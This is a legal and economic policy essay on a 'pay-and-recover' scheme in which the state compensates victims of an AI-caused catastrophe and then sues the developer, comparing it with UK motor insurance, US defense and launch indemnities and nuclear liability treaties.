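# Pay-and-recover: compensating victims of an AI catastrophe first, then suing the developer

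## What pay-and-recover is and why a state would pay first

Under pay-and-recover, the state compensates the victims of an AI catastrophe promptly, without waiting for a court to decide who was at fault. It then sues the company that developed the AI system to recover some or all of the money, which the developer owes only if it was at fault. No country appears to have such a scheme for AI. Governments do pay, or promise to pay, for losses from nuclear accidents, rocket launches, defense contracts and oil spills, but these schemes differ considerably in how they treat a company that has behaved badly.

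An injured person can already sue a developer in principle. After a catastrophe, that right may be worth little, because the losses can exceed what the company can pay and courts can take years to decide who was at fault.

### Why a lawsuit may not be enough

Whatever sum a court orders a developer to pay, victims can collect only from the company's cash, its saleable assets and whatever its insurers owe. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when the loss exceeds that total. This limit also weakens the company's incentive to prevent very large losses, because it can lose no more than everything it owns. It has no more financial reason to prevent a loss of ten times its assets than a loss equal to them.

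The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill that the advocacy group wrote for US state legislatures, opens with a finding that the possible harm is of a magnitude "no individual victim, deployer, or downstream provider can absorb or insure against" (a deployer is a business that puts a model to use). The finding does not list developers, whom the bill would make liable, but they may also be unable to absorb or insure against a large enough loss.

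Legal and evidentiary problems both delay compensation. Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few American precedents settle who pays when an AI agent, a model that acts on computer systems by itself, does damage. The developer and the business using the agent both shape its behavior, so each can blame the other. The law professor Ryan Calo says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that courts are unlikely under current law to impose strict liability, meaning liability without proof of carelessness, if they see AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to show that the company was negligent in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards.

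The developer holds most of the evidence for that. Courts can order a defendant to hand over internal records, but disclosure takes time, and so do appeals on questions that no higher court has yet answered. The Future of Life Institute, arguing for its model bill, calls the burden on victims impossible, which overstates the difficulty.

A hospital whose systems are down, or a small firm that has lost its customers' records, may not survive the wait. The basic case for having the state pay first is that it can borrow money and wait.

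### Three ways to divide a $40 billion loss

Suppose an AI-caused cyberattack costs third parties $40 billion (all figures here are illustrative). The developer bears the first $2 billion, called its retention, whether or not it was at fault, using its own funds or private insurance. The state covers the other $38 billion through a backstop, a public promise to pay losses that the developer and its private insurers do not pay. Creditors could collect another $15 billion from the developer before its assets ran out. The developer is judgment-proof for the remaining $23 billion, meaning that no legal rule can make it pay.

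If the developer took reasonable care, the state pays its $38 billion and does not recover any of it from the developer. The designs below differ in what happens when the developer was at fault.

A *fault exclusion* withdraws the public cover in that case. Fire policies have a similar clause that denies payment to an owner who burned down the building, but here the victims lose the money. They have to sue the developer, which can pay $17 billion in all, or 42.5 cents for each dollar of loss. The exclusion also gives victims an odd incentive to argue that the developer was careful, because the state would then pay them in full. The state saves $38 billion if it proves that the developer was careless.

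The state can instead promise an *indemnity without recourse*. An indemnity is a promise to bear another party's liability or loss, and recourse is the right of whoever pays compensation to recover it from someone else. The state pays the $38 billion and cannot reclaim it, however badly the developer behaved.

Under *pay-and-recover* the state pays the same $38 billion and then claims it back. It collects $15 billion, and taxpayers bear the other $23 billion.

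| Design, with the developer at fault | Victims receive | Victims left unpaid | Developer pays | Taxpayers bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault exclusion | $17 billion | $23 billion | $17 billion | $0 |
| Indemnity without recourse | $40 billion | $0 | $2 billion | $38 billion |
| Pay-and-recover | $40 billion | $0 | $17 billion | $23 billion |

The table leaves out legal costs and interest, and it assumes that the state would be as successful in court as the victims. If so, the developer pays the same amount under a fault exclusion as under pay-and-recover. Under an exclusion, the victims bear the $23 billion that nobody can collect, whereas pay-and-recover spreads it over all taxpayers.

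How much pay-and-recover improves on a plain indemnity depends on how much the developer can repay, here $15 billion. If the developer could repay the full $38 billion, the state would in effect have advanced the victims' money, at the cost of interest and legal fees. If creditors could reach nothing beyond the retention, taxpayers would bear the same loss as under an indemnity without recourse, plus the cost of the lawsuit. A state that has the right to sue but never uses it leaves taxpayers in much the same position.

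The main objection to a public promise of payment is that it weakens the developer's incentive to take care, which economists call moral hazard. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million and cuts the chance of the attack from 2 percent to 1 percent. It prevents $400 million of expected loss, so it is worth buying. But a developer that has an indemnity and faces no recourse risks only its $2 billion retention. The safeguard reduces the developer's own expected loss by just $20 million, so a developer that considers only its own money won't buy it.

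Recourse changes that calculation if failing to install the safeguard counts as fault. Without the safeguard, the developer faces a 2 percent chance of paying $17 billion, an expected cost of $340 million. With it, the developer faces a 1 percent chance of paying $2 billion, or $20 million. Spending $100 million on the safeguard therefore cuts that expected cost by $320 million. These figures assume that the state always sues, proves its case and collects. Each of those is doubtful, and any failure reduces the developer's saving. A state could also charge a fee for its promise that rises with the risk, which would restore part of the incentive to install the safeguard before anything goes wrong.

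### The legal terms of recovery

The state can recover from the developer through either subrogation or statutory recourse. In subrogation, it takes over the victim's claim, with its strengths and defects. If the victim is a business customer whose contract limits the developer's liability to a year's fees, the same limit may apply to the state. Statutory recourse is a separate right that a statute gives the state, so the victim's unfavorable contract or missed deadline need not defeat it.

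A pay-and-recover law has to specify a fault trigger, the conduct that the state must prove before it can recover from the developer. The trigger could be ordinary negligence. Gross negligence, an extreme departure from reasonable care, is harder to prove. Willful misconduct, which means deliberate wrongdoing or, in some legal systems, conscious disregard of a known and probable harm, is harder still. A legislature might also use breach of the developer's safety framework, its published account of how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its models.

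If the statute requires willful misconduct and the developer in the example was merely careless, the state recovers nothing and taxpayers bear all $38 billion. The test's position in the statute matters just as much. A fault exclusion for willful misconduct stops payment to the victims, while a fault trigger with the same wording exposes the developer to a claim after the victims have been paid.

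### Liability shields and liability bills in the United States

American lawmakers have argued mostly over whether developers should be liable, and much less over who pays when a liable developer cannot. California's legislature passed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that several state legislatures turned away from liability and toward transparency, partly because of the controversy over that bill. According to Material Tech's *Who's Liable for AI Harms*, another California bill, SB 813, would go further in developers' favor by letting private bodies certify AI models and giving the owners of certified models a broad shield against claims for injury and property damage. Such a shield alone is harder on victims than any of the three designs above, because it takes away their claim against the developer without providing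 public money instead.

In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, opposed relief of this kind. On September 15 he told a House committee that AI's creators should be "liable for what they build and generate", according to Bracken (2026), *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. In a television interview described in Pringle (2026), *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, he said AI companies were warning of a 10 percent chance of destroying the world while asking the government for a liability shield. He said the government would not take over their responsibility and that they could slow down whenever they wanted.

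That is a strong argument against an indemnity without recourse. It has less force against pay-and-recover, under which a developer at fault still owes the money and merely owes it to a different creditor. A critic who shares Bessent's view could reply that the taxpayer still bears $23 billion in the worked example, and the whole $38 billion if the developer was careful. The first complaint seems weak to me as a matter of incentives, 

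since refusing the victims would not draw another dollar from a company that has none left. The second points to a real concession. Under strict liability a careful developer would owe the full $17 billion that creditors can reach, and a backstop with a fault trigger lets it off after $2 billion.

Bessent also assumes that developers are liable today. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to attribute to an AI agent acting on its own. In the same article, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent might commit what would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable". If he is right, the state would recover very little through subrogation in such a case, because the victim would have no claim for the state to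 take over.

Several bills would close that gap. A proposal from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make a developer liable for failing to put reasonable limits on its models' hacking abilities. That test of fault closely fits the worked example. Representative Lori Trahan released the CLAIM Act (Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct) as a discussion draft on October 7, 2026. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Stanciuc adds that developers would be liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The features reported so far concern the victim's lawsuit, and the draft could still change.

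The AI LEAD Act, a bill by Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, would apply product liability to AI systems. The Senate Judiciary Committee's official summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, lists claims for defective design, failure to warn and breach of warranty. Individuals, groups of victims, state attorneys general and the federal Attorney General could sue within four years of discovering the harm and its cause. The summary lists no public fund and no right for the state to reclaim compensation it has paid.

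It does deal with the insolvent developer. If the developer cannot pay for the harm, a court may hold a deployer liable instead, and the deployer may then seek the money from the developer. This is a small private version of pay-and-recover, but the deployer has to recover the money from a company whose inability to pay may be the reason the deployer was held liable. A deployer may also be a far smaller business than the developer, so the rule can replace one defendant that cannot pay with another.

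The Future of Life Institute's model bill, published in July 2026, is the most demanding of these texts. It declares the development, training and release of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity and makes developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Any of the following would qualify:

- 100 or more deaths
- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
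- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months

If several frontier developers contributed to a model, a victim could collect the whole loss from any one of them, and that developer would then seek contributions from the others. This rule can reduce the judgment-proof problem by making more companies' assets available to victims, but it doesn't help when a single company built the model.

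The bill contains no public fund, no duty to insure and no state recourse. The attorney general may seek civil penalties, but these don't compensate victims and could draw on the same limited assets as their claims, unless bankruptcy law ranks the penalties behind them. Anyone adding a backstop would also need to address a clause that voids any contract requiring someone other than a frontier developer to indemnify a frontier developer for liability under the act. The clause's stated target is business contracts that push liability onto smaller companies, but read literally, it could also cover liability insurance policies or indemnity agreements with the government.

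Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove fault, and neither would a state that takes over their claims by subrogation. If the statute also had a fault trigger, which would let the state recover only from a negligent developer, the state would have a narrower right than the victims had. A legislature that adopts both strict liability and a fault trigger would have to decide whether it wants to reward careful developers in this way.

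The latest movement has been in the House, where Rep. Sara Jacobs' office announced the SAFE AI Act on November 19 (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The announcement includes required safety frameworks, incident reporting and civil penalties, but mentions neither compensation for victims nor a fund. A discussion draft available by early December would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, but it had not become law (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Such a liability rule could give the victims in the worked example a winning case, but they would still be suing a company with $17 billion to pay a $40 billion loss.

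## Paying victims before fault is decided

Before paying anyone, the state must decide whether a disaster qualifies for compensation, who may claim, what claimants must prove and what happens if the money runs short. British motor insurance is a useful model because the insurer often has to pay the victim first and argue later about who should bear the cost.

### How motor insurance keeps victims out of other people's disputes

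Drivers in the UK must carry insurance against injuring other people or damaging their property. Section 151 of the *Road Traffic Act 1988* limits an insurer's ability to refuse to pay victims because its customer broke the terms of the policy. Without that limit, the insurance would do victims little good.

Suppose a driver lies to get an insurance policy, giving the insurer grounds to cancel it, and then injures a pedestrian. A court orders the driver to pay the pedestrian £300,000. The insurer must pay that sum, plus costs and any interest on the judgment, even if it has already canceled the policy. It can then recover from the driver whatever it paid beyond what it would otherwise have owed, which here is the full amount.

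The rule also applies to drivers the policy does not cover, such as a friend who borrowed the car. The insurer pays the victim and may recover the money from the friend, or from a policyholder who caused or permitted the friend to drive. The main exception is for passengers who knew, or had reason to believe, that the vehicle was stolen.

Under section 151, an insurer must pay a victim's judgment even where it could otherwise have relied on an exclusion, and may then seek to recover the money. But the victim must first get that judgment against the driver, which normally means showing that the driver was careless. The insurer therefore pays before its dispute with the policyholder is resolved, but after fault is decided. According to Insurance Law Monthly's *Enforcing judgments against insurers*, most victims have been able to sue the insurer directly since 2003, which saves a step, but they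 must still prove fault. The insurer usually does not recover from a driver who was merely careless, because the policy covers carelessness.

Recourse can also hurt the person it was supposed to protect. In a judgment published by The National Archives, an injured man had let someone else drive the vehicle. The insurer wrote in 2007 that suing the driver would be pointless because, although it might have to pay the damages, the injured man would then have to reimburse it for having let the driver use the vehicle. A business would be in a similar position if its AI agent destroyed both the business's records and its customers'. A statute should specify whether such a business can claim compensation, owes repayment, or both.

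Some victims have no insurer to sue, because the driver had no policy or drove off. The Motor Insurers' Bureau (MIB), which every company selling motor insurance in the UK has to join, pays them under agreements with the government. MIB's *How we're run* lists separate agreements for uninsured and untraced drivers. In a hit-and-run case, MIB investigates and makes the award itself, because the victim has no known driver to sue.

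In 2024 the Bureau settled the claims of more than 34,000 people and paid out over £400 million, according to MIB's *2024 Annual Report and Accounts*. It recovered £17.8 million, including money from its foreign counterparts for accidents that foreign vehicles caused in the UK. In its latest business plan, MIB (2026) expects to pay £456.3 million and recover £18 million. In both cases recoveries are about 4 percent of payments.

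That figure is discouraging for anyone who hopes recourse will finance a scheme, though recovering money from an AI developer should be easier. Almost two-thirds of the Bureau's new claims in 2024 were hit-and-run cases, in which it may never find anyone to bill, and uninsured drivers may have few assets. In the worked example, if the state wins, it recovers $15 billion of the $38 billion it pays, or nearly 40 percent.

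Other motorists cover most of the Bureau's costs. The Bureau charges insurers a levy based on how much motor insurance they sell and what type, and insurers can pass that on in premiums. The £506.6 million levy in 2024 was about 2.3 percent of the industry's £22 billion in premiums.

### Self-driving cars

When software is driving, there may be no careless driver for the victim to sue. The *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* therefore drops the requirement to prove fault. Under section 2, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer is liable for the damage. In a letter to a member of Parliament, a minister explained that the aim was prompt compensation (Browne, 2024). Goudkamp calls the Act by far the most significant British legal development so far on civil liability for automated vehicles.

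The vehicle need only have partly caused the accident. "Damage" means death, injury and harm to property, but excludes the vehicle itself and goods it was carrying for payment. The insurer's liability for property damage is capped at £1.2 million per accident, the limit for compulsory motor insurance. A victim's own carelessness can reduce the payment.

Section 4 allows a policy to deny or limit compensation to insured people who are injured as a direct result of altering the car's software in ways the policy prohibits, or of failing to install updates that they know, or should know, are safety-critical. If the same conduct injures a bystander, the insurer still pays the bystander and may recover the money from the person responsible, as far as the policy allows. A pay-and-recover statute could copy this arrangement, denying compensation to a developer or deployer for its own losses while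 paying everyone else.

Section 5 lets the insurer claim against anyone else who is liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer. That party owes the insurer what it would have owed the victim, so the insurer may have to prove that the software was defective. The Act moves this difficult lawsuit from an injured person to a company with lawyers and money. Even so, the insurer may hesitate to sue, because it risks paying the manufacturer's legal costs if it loses, as Hogan Lovells' *The road ahead* points out. If the insurer recovers more than it paid the victim, it owes the victim the difference.

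These provisions depend on the vehicle having insurance. According to Slaughter and May's *Shaping the future of automated vehicles*, the government intends the Motor Insurers' Bureau (MIB) to be the insurer of last resort for incidents that uninsured drivers cause. MIB also plans to press for a right to recover its costs from manufacturers when the vehicle was at fault, so that ordinary motorists do not pay for technology failures. That would be close to pay-and-recover, with an industry body in place of the state.

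The 2018 Act has had little use so far. In September, Uber and the British company Wayve launched what Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026) described as London's first self-driving taxi service. But a licensed driver sits in every car, ready to intervene and legally responsible for the journey, according to Popa's *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026). Under the 2018 Act, a car is driving itself only if nobody needs to monitor it, so a crash in one of these taxis would probably fall under ordinary motor insurance. Britain opened a permit scheme for driverless services in May, but no operator had completed the first stage in London by early September. Fully driverless passenger services had yet to launch anywhere in Europe, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport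 in London?* (2026).

The legal framework is also unfinished. The 2018 Act applies to vehicles on an official list. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* provides for replacing that list with a system of authorization, but almost all of the newer Act depends on further regulations (Wright, Argo and Machin, *UK government's call for evidence on automated vehicle regulation*, 2026). In June the government was still consulting on the safety principles that the 2024 Act requires (Lewis Silkin, *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that full rules were due in 2027. Section 2 has been in force since April 2021, but so far there is little evidence from it about how quickly insurers pay or how often they recover from manufacturers.

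### Why motor insurance is an imperfect model

British motor insurers paid £11.9 billion on 2.5 million claims in 2025, according to Insurance Age's *Motor claims hit £11.9bn in 2025* (2026), or about £4,800 per claim. The average annual policy cost £564, according to the Association of British Insurers' *£11.9 billion paid out in 2025 to support motorists*. With so many small accidents, insurers can estimate next year's losses from previous years and charge accordingly.

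No such record exists for AI catastrophes. The $40 billion attack in the worked example would cost more than twice as much as a year of British motor claims, and it would be a single event that may have no precedent. There is no pool of premiums to pay for it, and a levy on a handful of AI developers could not raise the money quickly, so the state would have to borrow.

Even the motor system treats catastrophes separately. Since 2019 the Motor Insurers' Bureau (MIB) has been responsible for compensating victims of terrorist attacks that involve vehicles. MIB says it bought reinsurance (insurance for insurers) against that risk for £8.4 million in 2024.

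Motor law is still a useful model for the order of payment and for keeping innocent victims out of disputes about someone else's misconduct. But a car crash rarely shuts down thousands of distant businesses, so motor law is a poor guide to how much the state should promise or which financial losses it should cover.

### Declaring a covered event

A car crash needs no formal declaration, but a declaration for an AI catastrophe would establish once, for all claimants, that an AI system contributed to the event and which dates and computer systems it affected. Without one, each hospital and shop would have to prove separately that the attacker was an AI system.

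Whoever makes the declaration would commit the state to paying perhaps $38 billion, and so would have a strong reason to delay. The statute could limit their discretion by setting numerical thresholds and a deadline of, say, 30 days, and letting claimants ask a court to enforce it. The thresholds should be based on the kinds of loss the scheme covers. If they were based only on physical damage, an attack that stopped card payments for a week could cost billions without qualifying.

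The declaration should not decide who was at fault, or the developer would have good reason to fight it in court while victims waited. It does need a test of causation. The 2018 Act covers an accident that the vehicle only partly caused, but the same test would be very broad for cyberattacks. Criminals use AI for routine work such as writing fraudulent emails, so the state could have to cover most cybercrime. A narrower test would require that an AI system carried out a substantial part of the attack, although officials would still face difficult cases.

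Any test that limits payment to harm caused by AI treats similar victims differently. A hospital shut down by an AI agent would receive public money, but one shut down by a human gang would not. A fund for all catastrophic cyberattacks would avoid this, but the state would often have no AI developer to sue.

Investigators may also fail to identify the model. The Bureau pays hit-and-run victims even if nobody finds the driver, and an AI scheme could do the same. The state would then also have to cover the developer's $2 billion retention, raising its bill from $38 billion to $40 billion, and it would have no developer to sue.

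### Who may claim, and for what

How much the state pays depends most on how it treats pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not result from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. For example, a shop suffers pure economic loss when an attack on its bank stops the shop from taking payments. Section 2 of the 2018 Act does not cover such losses.

Suppose the $40 billion in the worked example consists of $3 billion for deaths and injuries, $7 billion for property damage and $30 billion for pure economic loss. Of the $30 billion, businesses whose own systems the attack shut down lost $12 billion, and their customers and suppliers lost the other $18 billion. These figures are invented, but in a cyberattack, lost business could easily exceed physical damage.

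| Losses covered | Total covered | State pays | State's cost after recovery | Losses outside the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury and property | $10 billion | $8 billion | $0 | $30 billion |
| Also lost business at companies attacked directly | $22 billion | $20 billion | $5 billion | $18 billion |
| All losses | $40 billion | $38 billion | $23 billion | $0 |

In each case the developer pays the first $2 billion of covered losses. The fourth column assumes that the developer was at fault, that the state can collect up to $15 billion more from it, and that people outside the scheme collect nothing. They might collect nothing because British and American courts often reject negligence claims for pure economic loss. If they have valid claims, they will compete with the state for the same $15 billion, and the statute must specify how to divide it.

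The middle option is probably the most defensible. It covers the businesses that the attack hit directly, without requiring the state to trace losses through every supply chain. It is still harsh on a small supplier whose only customer closes for a month. A legislature could cover suppliers too, but cap the payment to each business.

Definitions can move billions of dollars from one row of the table to another. Legal systems may differ on whether corrupted data counts as damaged property. If $4 billion of the directly attacked businesses' losses was the cost of restoring data, and the statute treated that as property damage, the state would pay $12 billion under the narrowest option instead of $8 billion.

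The statute should also say whether insurance companies may claim. If victims' own insurers had already paid $10 billion of the $40 billion, excluding those insurers would cut the state's payment under the broadest option from $38 billion to $28 billion. Excluding them seems fair because they charged premiums for the risk, but they might respond by raising prices or refusing to cover attacks by AI.

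### What claimants have to prove

Under section 2, a victim has to show that the vehicle was driving itself, that it helped cause the accident, and what the damage was. Even this can require evidence the victim doesn't have. In a statement to the UK Parliament, a minister acknowledged that insurers will need timestamped data from the vehicle to show whether its self-driving system was active.

After an AI attack, the state could publish a description of the affected software, the dates of the attack and the traces the attacker left. A claimant would then show that it used the software, that its systems failed on those dates, and what the failure cost, without needing the developer's internal records. For a small business, proof of the outage could be enough for a fixed payment based on the size of the business. A claim for $50 million would need financial accounts and an independent check.

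Simple rules attract fraud. MIB described defeating a dishonest claim of about £4 million after surveillance revealed inconsistencies in the claimant's account. The claimant had said that an untraced driver left them needing long-term care. Investigators can do this for one large claim but not for 200,000 small ones, so the state would have to audit a sample and keep the right to take money back.

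Lenient checking may do little to reduce what the state recovers. Suppose that $4 billion of the $38 billion goes to claims that would fail in court, and the state can recover only for valid ones. It would still have a $34 billion claim, more than twice what it can collect, so the invalid claims would cost taxpayers $4 billion without reducing the recovery.

The scheme needs a special rule for careless victims. Most organizations have some weakness in their security, and if the scheme reduced payments for every weakness, it would have to decide fault in thousands of small cases. It could instead pay individuals and small businesses in full, and reduce payments only to large organizations that failed to install an update they knew, or should have known, was critical. This test comes from section 4, which applies it to car owners.

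### Early payments and a limited fund

Victims can still wait months for payment even when fault doesn't have to be decided first. The Bureau has handled claims for decades, but at the end of 2024 it still took 271 days to settle one, down from 320 at the start of the year. MIB reports that it received about 23,000 new claims that year and had an average of 167 claims staff. An attack with 200,000 claimants would bring almost nine times as many claims all at once, to an agency that might be less than a month old.

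The state therefore needs to make interim payments, meaning partial payments before it has assessed the whole claim. Medical costs, wages and the cost of restoring essential services are sensible priorities. These payments are riskier if the legislature has capped the scheme, because officials must divide a fixed sum before they know the total loss.

Suppose the scheme covers all losses but limits public money to $20 billion. With the developer's $2 billion, there is $22 billion for claims that eventually total $40 billion, or 55 cents on the dollar. Early estimates of the loss range from $30 billion to $60 billion. If officials use the low estimate, they will pay about 73 cents on the dollar. After paying half the claims, they will have spent nearly $15 billion, leaving about 37 cents on the dollar for the rest. If they plan for $60 billion instead, they can pay everyone about 37 cents at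 first and raise that to 55 cents once they know the total.

Section 151 contains a similar rule for property damage. If claims from one accident total £3 million, the £1.2 million limit means each claimant gets 40 percent of their claim. The calculation includes payments that the insurer is likely to owe later, which partly protects people who claim late. But if earlier payments have used up most of the money, a late claimant gets only what is left.

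The limit does not apply to death or injury, for which the insurer has to pay the whole judgment. If the capped scheme gave injured people the same priority, paying their $3 billion in full would leave $19 billion for the other $37 billion of claims. Other claimants would receive just over 51 cents on the dollar, a loss of less than four cents.

### What claimants sign

A claimant who accepts an interim payment should only have to agree that it counts toward the final amount and that the state can take it back if the claim proves invalid. Someone who needs money for rent or surgery is in no position to bargain over legal rights.

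Before making a final payment, the state will want the claimant to sign a release giving up the right to sue for the same loss, since otherwise a victim could collect twice. The release should cover only what the state has paid. A business that receives 55 cents on the dollar should keep its claim for the other 45, and an injured person should be able to claim again if a new condition appears. Some injuries need a different kind of settlement. The Motor Insurers' Bureau pays some seriously injured people an annual sum for life and is setting aside £31.6 million this year toward such payments.

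If the state plans to rely on the victim's claim, it will also need an assignment, which transfers that claim to the state. The document should preserve the claim for the state's use, because a release that cancels the developer's debt may leave nothing to transfer.

It should also state the amount of the loss. Section 5 of the 2018 Act lets an insurer claim against others only after a judgment, an arbitration award or an enforceable agreement has settled what the insurer owes the victim. The equivalent rule for AI should let the state sue to recover interim payments while it is still assessing final ones.

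Claimants should also promise to provide documents and witnesses for the state's case against the developer. This duty needs to begin with the first interim payment. A hospital that reinstalls its servers on the day of the attack may erase the best record of how the AI system got in, so the state should offer to pay for copying the affected drives before the hospital restores them.

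## What existing indemnity schemes let the state recover

After paying victims, a state can reclaim the money from the company at fault only if a statute, treaty or contract gives it that right. Most existing indemnity schemes do not. Under some, the state bears the cost of the company's misconduct. Under American launch law, victims can lose the public money and have to bear that cost themselves.

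How close a scheme comes to pay-and-recover depends on who pays the victims, what changes if the company was at fault, whether victims lose their cover in that case, and whether the state can recover from the company afterward. In nuclear law, the company that runs a plant is called the operator, and an AI developer would be in roughly the same position.

### Defense contracts

Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, lets the president authorize agencies to make contracts that ordinary procurement law forbids, if this would help national defense. Agencies can use it to indemnify contractors against risks that the contract defines as "unusually hazardous or nuclear". The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Extraordinary Contractual Actions* lets only the head of an agency approve such an indemnity, which may exceed the money Congress has appropriated. An AI developer working on a defense contract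 could in principle get this protection if the agency agreed to define its model's risks as unusually hazardous.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Indemnification Under Public Law 85-804* (1984) contains the standard terms. Private insurance pays first. The government then covers third parties' claims for death, injury and property damage, and damage to the contractor's property and the government's own. The contractor pays the deductible on its insurance, and if it later buys less insurance, the government does not cover the difference. The government can pay victims directly once the agency head decides the amount is "just and reasonable".

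Third parties can also claim for loss of use of property. In the worked example, that might cover a business whose computers the attack disabled, but probably not its suppliers' losses.

Suppose a contractor's plant explodes and none of the loss is insured. The neighbors lose $300 million, the contractor loses $200 million of buildings, and the government loses $100 million of equipment inside. If the contractor was careless, the government bears the whole $600 million. If one of the contractor's "principal officials" caused the explosion through willful misconduct or bad faith, the government still covers the neighbors' $300 million, but it doesn't cover the contractor's buildings and can claim against the contractor for its own equipment.

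The clause defines principal officials narrowly, as directors, officers, managers and other representatives who run substantially all of the contractor's business, all its operations at one site, or a separate major industrial operation. An engineer who skips a safety test to meet a deadline would not count. At an AI company, the definition would cover the chief executive but could leave out the people who decide how to test a model and whether the results are good enough.

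Even when a principal official is at fault, the government seems unable to recover what it paid the neighbors. In that case, the contractor loses its indemnity for government claims "other than those arising through subrogation". If the government pays the neighbors $300 million and takes over their claims, its lawsuit arises through subrogation, so the contractor is still indemnified against it. If the government won $300 million in court, it would then owe the contractor the same amount.

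The clause doesn't limit the exception to narrower cases, such as a government that pays an injured federal employee and then takes over the employee's claim, though the drafters may have had such a case in mind. The broad reading also fits the rest of the paragraph, which withdraws cover for losses to the contractor and the government but not for losses to third parties. I would treat the clause as an indemnity without recourse for third-party losses, unless a court or the responsible agencies have read it differently.

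A legislature that copied this wording into an AI scheme could therefore cancel its own right of recovery by accident. In the worked example, the state would pay $38 billion, take over the victims' claims and collect $15 billion that the developer could then demand back. Statutory recourse might avoid this, because a claim under it would not arise through subrogation. It would be safer to state in the indemnity that it does not cover the state's recovery claim.

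The Federal Acquisition Regulation forbids agencies from using the 1958 law in a way that encourages "carelessness and laxity". This may make officials more selective about which indemnities they grant, but it does not give the government a claim after an accident.

The clause also lets the government take over the contractor's defense against victims. That power would be awkward under pay-and-recover, because government lawyers might argue in one court that the developer had been careful and later argue in another that it had been negligent. A state that pays victims before they sue also has less need to defend the developer. The contractor's duties to report claims promptly and supply evidence are more useful, and an AI scheme could copy them.

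### Rocket launches

An American launch company needs a license from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and must show that it can pay for the largest loss the agency reasonably expects, usually by buying insurance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025), the FAA can require at most $500 million for third-party claims and $100 million for damage to government property, or less if the world insurance market cannot supply that much at a reasonable cost.

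The U.S. Code's *Paying claims exceeding liability insurance and financial responsibility requirements* says the government may pay successful claims above the required insurance, up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, or roughly $4 billion today. If a launch with $500 million of insurance caused $1.7 billion of damage, the insurers would pay $500 million and the government could pay the other $1.2 billion. For damage above the federal limit, victims again have only the company's own assets. In the worked example, the same limit would leave unpaid about $34 billion of the $38 billion public share.

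Congress still has to provide the money, and it can refuse. If a court finds that liability may exceed the insurance, the president has 90 days to send Congress a compensation plan. The Senate then has up to 60 days of continuous session to consider a plan that needs new money or legal authority. The procedure also begins with claims against the company, so it does little for a victim who needs money in the first month.

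If the launch company was careless, the government still pays, and the statute gives it no right to recover the money. If the damage resulted from the licensee's willful misconduct, the statute bars the government from paying that part of the claim. Victims can then pursue only the company and its insurers, whose policies may also exclude deliberate wrongdoing. Launch law therefore never lets the government pay victims first and then recover the money from the company.

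The statute and the FAA's regulation also differ on whose misconduct bars payment. The statute names "the licensee or transferee", meaning the company that holds the launch license. The regulation, *United States payment of excess third-party liability claims* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its rules), names "the party seeking payment", which could be a supplier or customer, since the indemnity protects them too.

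Suppose a supplier knowingly sells a dangerous valve with falsified test results, and the launch company, which holds the license, doesn't know. The rocket falls on a town, and the victims sue both companies. The statute allows the government to pay on behalf of both because the licensee did nothing wrong. Under the regulation, the government could pay on behalf of the launch company but not the supplier.

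If the launch company was the deliberate wrongdoer and the victims sue an innocent satellite owner, the regulation would allow payment but the statute forbids it. A regulation cannot normally authorize spending that a statute prohibits, so the satellite owner would probably get no federal help. An AI developer might have a cloud provider, several contractors and thousands of business customers. A fault rule for such a group has to specify whose conduct counts, and a victim's payment should not depend on which of them the victim sued.

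If a launch insurer refuses a claim because of an exclusion that is usual for that kind of policy, the government may pay from the first dollar. The eCFR limits this to risks that cannot be insured at reasonable rates. Under an equivalent rule for AI, if insurers stopped covering attacks by AI agents, the state would be responsible for the developer's $2 billion retention. The developer would then pay nothing toward the loss unless the state had a right to recover the money from it.

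Congress has repeatedly renewed the launch indemnity instead of making it permanent. SpaceNews reported in December 2024 that the final text of the annual defense bill moved the expiry date from September 2025 to September 2028, and the bill became law that month. The deadline applies to license applications, so a later launch can still be covered if the company applied in time.

Even after withdrawing the indemnity, the United States could still face claims from other countries, because two space treaties make the launching country liable to them for damage its space objects cause. Some countries' space laws make the operator repay the state in such cases, but the American indemnity provisions do not.

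### Nuclear treaties

The nuclear treaties aim to compensate victims and to avoid hindering the nuclear industry. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Paris Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy* (2022), whose members are mostly in western Europe, makes the plant's operator liable even if it took every reasonable precaution. Victims generally cannot sue anyone else for nuclear damage. Member states must normally set the operator's liability at €700 million or more per accident, but they can set lower amounts for less dangerous installations and for transport.

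The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Brussels Convention Supplementary to the Paris Convention* (2022) adds public money to what the operator pays. When the operator is liable for €700 million, the country where the plant is provides the next €500 million, and all member states together provide another €300 million. Victims can therefore claim up to €1.5 billion without suing separately for each part.

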